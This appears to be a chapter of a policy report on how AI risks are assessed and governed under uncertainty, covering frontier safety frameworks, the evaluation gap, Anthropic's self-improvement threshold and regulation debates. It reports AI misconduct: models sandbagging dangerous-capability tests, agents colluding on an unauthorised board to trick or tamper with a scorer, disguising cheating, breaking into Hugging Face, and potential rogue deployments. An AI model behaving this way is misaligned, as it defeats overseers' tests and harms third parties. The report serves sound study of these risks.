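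6. Staff assess the remaining risk, and managers decide whether to release the model.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a company decides in advance to treat as dangerous. Companies often describe it in words, such as the ability to give novices meaningful help with a weapon, and testers have to judge which test scores would amount to meaningful help. Some companies also set a lower alert level so that they can start preparing before a model reaches the threshold.

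In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take specific actions if a model reaches the threshold. If tests show that a model could give novices such help, the company will guard the weights better against theft, restrict who can use the model and monitor its use in real time. The company makes this promise before it has a finished product to sell, when it is easier to be strict. But Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

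Twelve companies published or updated such commitments in 2025, in documents called frontier AI safety frameworks. The frameworks cover different dangers and require different responses, as four of them show.

| Company | Dangers covered | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
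| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Stop development |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Keep the model from the public unless safeguards are adequate |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Loss of control, misuse | Do not deploy |

Most frameworks focus on sudden disasters. GAO's definition of technology assessment also covers indirect and delayed effects, but few companies set thresholds for them. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that employers want fewer junior writers and that a small share of AI companion users become lonelier. A model could contribute to both effects and still pass every test in the table.

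### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release tests to reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. For example, a model that does very well on exams may be little help in an office, where the work is messier, and a model that seemed harmless in testing may do damage once millions of people use it.

Some tests do not measure what their names suggest. A model can sometimes reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Tests can also miss faults that appear only when a model is in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet the warmer models scored about as well as more reliable ones on standard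 tests.

Rare behaviour is easy to miss for a purely statistical reason. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. Testers who run 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If each agent did one task, a harmful behaviour that occurs once in every 10,000 tasks would occur three times on average.

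Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, when regulators found software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but AI models have picked up something similar in training. In its written reasoning during evaluations, for example, OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility that it was being tested. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected until a model is in use.

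A model's score also depends on how testers set up the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. An assessor who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what a skilled user could get from the same model.

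The adapted result also left no room on the scale for a better model. Such a test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by the summer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation METR, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Tests are therefore least informative about the newest models, the ones companies most need to assess.

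### Reports that go out of date

International assessments of AI are falling behind the technology. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. By October its leaders had published an update and an article about the problem, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Over the same period, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

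The second report, published in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025. It said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured agents completing tasks that take a person more than three hours, though on its own set of tasks. Ministers reading the report that summer could still rely on it for the kinds of risk involved, but not for what the latest agents could do.

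The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In the UN (2026) announcement, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities and that governments are making important decisions under great uncertainty. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, and it will describe models that companies have already replaced if the evidence lags as far behind as it did in 2025.

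### Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company approaching one of its own thresholds. The danger is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development.

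Anthropic assessed its distance from this point in February 2026, partly by surveying its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the assessment in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion, because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all the research by itself.

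Anthropic said in its next risk report, in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). At Anthropic's invitation, METR spent 11 weeks checking this using the company's internal data. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

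The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is another reason not to rely on surveys, although people can become far more productive at their own tasks without the whole company advancing at the same rate.

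Even an agreed figure for the pace would not settle whether Anthropic had reached the threshold, because the threshold counts only the progress that AI causes. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest way of dividing it, if g is the measured pace and s is AI's share of the increase, the pace that AI alone would produce is:

1 + s(g − 1)

| Estimate of the measured pace | Pace from AI alone, if its share is 80% |
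|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.8 (high end) | 2.44 |

The threshold is 2, so the central estimate is slightly below it and the high end is well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have passed the threshold already. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more guarded. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed their early warning threshold. If so, the August report had understated the acceleration.

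On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis, which is sensible when a measurement takes 11 weeks and has a wide margin of error. But the decision then depends on the company's own forecast, and a company that wanted to delay it could forecast less progress.

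According to thezvi, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and one of their collaborators, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In May, the reviewers correctly identified what the company's argument left out, but they did not expect the omission to matter so soon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

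In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from METR and Redwood found for the week of 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

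OpenAI first reported that the agents had tried to get solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents were most often trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. They wrongly worried that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. They also tried to make their cheating look legitimate, though they rarely seemed intent on deceiving people.

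Assessors had described several parts of the break-in beforehand. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models were increasingly finding loopholes in their tests, and that researchers worried agents might collude, though they had little evidence for this. They also wrote that agents lost track of longer tasks and could not work independently for as long as a loss of control would require. Five months later, agents kept up a joint effort for days, so that description of their abilities was already out of date. The break-in does not contradict the paper's main conclusion, because it was far less serious than a loss of control as the paper defines it, where recovery is extremely costly or impossible.

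METR came closer in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, looking for signs that they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become much more robust within months. This is close to what happened in July but not an exact match, because the agents in July had permission to run, though not to do what they did.

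OpenAI took part in METR's study and received a private report. Unlike CFC makers before 1974, it must therefore have known of the general danger. But METR had not said which test would go wrong, when, or who would be harmed. Such a general warning is a good reason to watch all agents closely, but it is little help in choosing which test to postpone. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Anyone who had noticed the boards in May would have had about two months' notice of a much more specific problem.

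OpenAI's framework was a poor fit for the event. Its list of dangers in 2025 included cyberattacks and self-improvement, but had no separate category for agents that break rules on their own. Google DeepMind's framework did cover misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. The harm also occurred during the test, before there was a release to approve or refuse. The biologists at Asilomar had treated the experiment itself as the hazard and matched the laboratory's safeguards to its risks. A test of hacking ability needs the same treatment, because it gives a model a reason to hack and the means to do it.

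### Warnings that came true and precautions taken

People had described the underlying problem long before. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we use a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. In 2016 Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and colleagues discussed "reward hacking" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, giving the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so switches off its vision. Ten years later, AI agents attacked the systems that scored them in order to get a good score.

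This is real foresight, and it has something in common with the cases that Parson thought societies handle well. Researchers had already seen simple programs exploit faults in simulators to score well, and the danger followed from the way developers train machines to pursue a score. Amodei and his colleagues could therefore predict what kind of thing would go wrong without guessing what AI would look like in 2026, though they gave no date or probability that anyone could check.

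A fair count would include the warnings that were followed by little harm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay caused few problems and may have been reasonable, but anyone who considers only the warnings about reward hacking will overrate the people who issue warnings.

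In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold that would require those safeguards. These decisions are the clearest evidence that if-then commitments can change what a company does. They do not show that the safeguards prevented an attack, since perhaps no one would have attempted one.

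A precaution can fail after a company has adopted it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen what passes between users and a model, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is reports. A company can respond correctly to a test result and still be less protected than it believes, so somebody has to test the safeguards as well as the model.

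### What company disclosures can establish

Nearly all the evidence about unreleased models comes from the companies that own them. This evidence is strongest when it embarrasses the company. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a break-in by its own agents, so its admission is good evidence that one occurred, but much weaker evidence of how common such events are. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Companies that look harder will find more incidents, so a ranking by reported incidents might make the most careful company look the worst.

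Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026 and found that its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. Business Today reports that another system sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. These figures show that the monitors were catching things, but assessors most need to know how many harmful actions the monitors missed, and nobody can work that out from the number blocked.

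The direction of any bias is also unclear, and outsiders cannot correct for a company's interests without knowing whether it would rather seem to be progressing quickly or slowly. Research sponsors usually want their products to look safe, as Ravetz's examples suggest. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published its findings, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before.

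Independent reviewers help, as they did in correcting the account of why agents attacked Hugging Face, but they work on terms that the companies accept. METR let each participant in its spring study withdraw silently and redact private information. It also says that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, and that its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. For the July incident, three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards had worked or how far the intruders had got, which another company would want to know first before running a similar test.

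The acceleration study had the best access but was also the most heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is convenient for Anthropic, but the difficulty is real, because faster competitors would add to the risk that METR was measuring. Readers have only METR's word that the redacted evidence supports its conclusion, and METR says that much of that evidence could be read in more than one way.

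## Whether governments should act early on AI, wait or build resilience

Governments have to make AI policy with evidence that the companies they might regulate largely control. They face the evidence dilemma: if they act early, their rules may miss the real danger or stop useful work, but if they wait for better evidence, it may arrive after the harm. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) described the same problem and warned that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks.

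The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma of control but has an extra cause. Collingridge thought people learn a technology's effects mainly by living with it. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* also attributes the dilemma to unequal information, because companies know things about their models that officials don't. Laws can narrow this gap by requiring companies to share test results, although officials still won't know what AI will do in ten years.

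### Whether AI fits Collingridge's premises

Collingridge's dilemma applies to AI only if control gets harder while people are still learning what AI does. The speed of change makes that more likely. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

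Rapid AI development also produces some evidence sooner. People used CFCs for about four decades before anyone suspected a danger to the ozone layer, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. But a lesson about one model may not apply to its successor, which may be only months away.

AI is less entrenched than the number of users suggests. A third of people in OECD countries used generative AI in 2025, and by December 2026 a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune. But Gallup found that only 16% of American employees used it at work every day in the third quarter of 2026. Most other employees could probably manage without it for a while, whereas few commuters in 1980 could have managed without their cars.

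The US government inadvertently tested whether AI can be withdrawn once it is in use when, on 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everybody because it could not check its users' citizenship, and that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July. No government could have withdrawn the motor car for that long at such short notice. However, customers could still use older models and rival products, so withdrawing AI as a whole would be much harder.

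AI seems to be most entrenched inside the companies that make it. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also has public shareholders, who may resist a long delay. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model.

Competition discourages AI companies from slowing down. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the head of a cybersecurity company predicts that China may go ahead if the United States stops. Still, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Google, meanwhile, released four new models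 between mid-October and 18 November. Companies can evidently tolerate short delays, but none has yet shown that it would accept a long one.

### Trial and error when an error may be final

Collingridge, Popper and Lindblom all recommended some form of trial and error, which works only if people can still correct the mistake afterwards. Many people who want early action on AI think that one mistake might be final. Their argument is roughly this:

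1. Developers may soon build AI systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or outwit their overseers.
2. If such a system pursued the wrong goal, people might be unable to stop it.
3. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before this can happen.
4. So developers who carry on until something goes badly wrong may discover the limit only by crossing it.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is little use if the driver cannot see the edge, so Häggström wants to stop the car. The comparison assumes a canyon is nearby, which sceptics dispute.

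Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about AI as an existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might begin. Many papers described AI in human terms, and some tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious. Few considered the infrastructure, companies and political decisions that these scenarios would depend on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove or disprove the scenarios, and that regulators should pay more attention to how people are building and using AI now.

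The conclusion of a weak literature can still be true, and the review covers only part of this literature. Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The argument above also doesn't depend on machines being conscious. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get a good score on a test.

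Some recent warnings about AI specify a timeframe. In September 2026, Amodei said that within six to 12 months, badly behaved AI agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says most people in Christiano's field think such extreme dangers are more likely a few years away. Neither man gave a numerical probability, so a year without such disasters would not prove either of them wrong.

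The premise that the first severe error could be final is therefore speculative, and so is the premise that recoverable failures will come first and teach people enough. If nine out of ten serious AI failures were recoverable, and each were independent of the others, the chance that the first three would all be recoverable would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Trial and error would then be reasonable only if people learned a great deal from the first failure or two. The July break-in was recoverable, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody knows the real proportion of recoverable failures.

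### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a government that lacks evidence should begin with laws that produce it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Knowing little about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to start collecting information.

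They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine and the United States met one. A government can adopt any of these measures without first deciding which AI risks are real.

Casper and colleagues doubt that the evidence will accumulate on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents may turn up in court. A legal duty to keep records would make it harder for a company to protect itself by staying ignorant.

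A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The shuttle fleet eventually lost two craft in 135 flights, and at that rate nine flights in a row would all succeed about 87% of the time. But engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches. Their inspection reports were much better evidence of danger than the number of safe landings, and process rules are meant to obtain such reports.

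Casper and colleagues compare demands for more proof about AI with earlier campaigns for tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three such demands, which are hard to tell apart, without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess the source of each. The demands come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill.

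The exercise shows how easily people who profit from delay can ask for more evidence, but it is less useful for judging whether the request is reasonable. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused it in men. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. Companies' interests are also harder to judge with AI, because the heads of several AI companies now warn the public about their product, whereas tobacco companies denied that theirs was dangerous.

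One target of the criticism is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others called for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 had industry ties not disclosed in the article. The two groups' policy views are fairly similar. Bommasani's group also favoured a registry and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about them, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify delaying a ban.

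Companies may object that reporting rules are a burden and will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that any stricter laws would result from what lawmakers had learned. This is a good answer as long as someone in government can understand the reports. A more serious limitation is that reporting rules do not stop anyone from doing anything dangerous, so if an irreversible error is close, they may only document it.

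Karnofsky proposed that companies publish rough safety commitments without waiting for research or legislation, then try them out and improve them, much as they do with their products. He suggested that critics pay less attention to how rigorous the first version is and more to how often a company revises it. The approach has produced usable commitments quickly, but it also leaves companies free to weaken them.

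### Slow adoption and resilience

Companies can invent a new AI method quickly, but turning it into a product takes longer, and getting hospitals or courts to rely on it takes longer still. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread like electricity or the internet, with use in safety-critical work lagging decades behind what the technology can do. If they are right, governments will have time to watch for problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, allowing only a few companies to build advanced models would give those companies a great deal of power and deprive many network defenders of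 useful tools.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but expects AI to change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. American adoption figures for 2026 fit their forecast reasonably well. The trouble is that the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a company's own tests, and Anthropic's models speed up research inside Anthropic. Neither had to wait for cautious customers. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with job losses, which depend on many employers changing how they work, but much less time to deal with dangers that begin in a developer's laboratory.

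Their case against restriction also doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, as a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out.

The Mila guide also favours resilience and advises reducing society's vulnerabilities, but it doesn't assume that AI will spread slowly. For instance, a hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is safer whether an AI agent, a criminal gang or a faulty update causes the failure. Managers can see that the hospital is vulnerable without knowing how likely an AI attack is, and the preparation is useful even if no such attack comes.

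Resilience reduces the harm from wrong decisions, so it makes almost every other policy safer, including waiting. It still requires some foresight, because no government can protect everything and each must choose between hospitals, banks and power stations. It also works only against harms that people can recover from, so it does not address Häggström's worry.

### Slowing the leading companies

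Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that people can build it safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants companies to slow down. He proposes laws for companies at or near the leading edge of AI, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail:

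- Companies would assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with almost the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
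- Officials could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

These rules cover training and internal use, so unlike a rule about releases, they could have applied to the tests that led to the July break-in.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model helps to build its successor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, during which new models can still do safety and security research. It has also moved the start of pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

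Forecasters expect these measures to cause only a short delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate how much waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

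| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two. On this estimate, a 60-day wait would give them about four months. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

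All three estimates come from the same group or its model, so they are not independent, and nobody has been able to test the model on an event like this. The estimates also leave out one purpose of waiting, which is to let people study an AI model before it helps to build another. Fourteen days may be too short for that as well, since OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards for about two months before the break-in.

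Competition makes a longer delay difficult. If only American companies waited, a four-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead over China that Amodei describes. Lifland thinks people need many years to make superintelligent AI safe, and concludes that this will probably require an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause research as soon as possible to show it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, the country would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds the group's plan for cooperation a bit like a fairy tale, and two AI forecasting systems put the chance of such a treaty at about 1% and 2%. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO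 Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and still advises him, thinks Amodei's proposals already go too far. In August he compared pre-release approval to queuing at the office that issues American driving licences, and predicted that China would win while companies waited (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they were afraid of their unreleased models, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that asking for regulation instead would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" (full post in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026)). Axios reported that he made the same charge against the November plan.

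Regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, does not require bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is to be expected because a regulated company has much at stake, while each member of the public has very little. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that companies can also gain influence through their greater expertise and by exchanging staff with the regulator. Both are likely in AI, where few people outside the leading companies have worked on the most advanced models.

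The charge is most convincing for tests and audits. Their cost would burden a new company approaching the leading edge more than Anthropic, which can spread it over far more customers. The charge is less convincing for the waiting period, because a rule aimed at large advances would slow the leader and give followers a chance to catch up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in many areas, and wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they obey the rules. Keeping that liability answers one of Sacks's objections, that an approval process would replace product liability. A rule can profit Anthropic and still make people safer, so legislators have to examine each rule as well as the motives of the person proposing it.

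Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily also has a weakness, because a rival that cannot check a delay has little reason to match it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company told investors about a delay in October and a false statement could have legal consequences. A law could require every company to admit independent evaluators, who would help verify delays.

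### How the EU and the United States handle the timing

The EU passed an AI law early and later gained the power to enforce it, while the United States avoided a general law and intervened when particular models worried officials.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The AI Act of 2024 | An executive order of June 2026, and older export controls |
| Before release | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | Companies may give the government up to 30 days' early access |
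| Power to stop a model | The European Commission can restrict its sale | No general power, but officials used export controls in June 2026 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the voluntary framework |

Early AI legislation did not require much foresight. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The Commission could enforce those rules only from 2 August 2026, more than five years after the draft. The Centre for Future Generations worries that the Act was premature and may commit institutions to an approach that doesn't suit the way AI develops.

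*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* is more optimistic and presents the Act as an answer to Collingridge. It points to regulatory sandboxes, in which officials can suspend a supervised trial if it reveals a serious danger, and companies avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan. This should make individual products easier to correct. If the Act itself proves badly designed, legislators will still have to amend it, which is slow.

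The Act also exempts some research and testing before a product goes on sale. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts tests like the one behind the July break-in outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, which may help settle the question.

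American officials began to control AI releases before they had a framework for doing so. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no clear threshold for doing so. The June executive order said it created no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

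The American approach has one quality that Collingridge wanted, because officials acted within hours and lifted the restriction 19 days later. But people can learn from a decision only if they know what it was supposed to achieve. Anthropic says the government gave it no specifics on 12 June, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. So outsiders cannot judge whether the withdrawal prevented harm, or what made the models acceptable by July.

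Congress may give the government clearer legal authority to block unsafe AI models. Before the November 2026 elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would do this and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders want a law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may resist. Congress would still have to define "unsafe", and for now officials would have to apply that definition using tests that the companies mostly run themselves.
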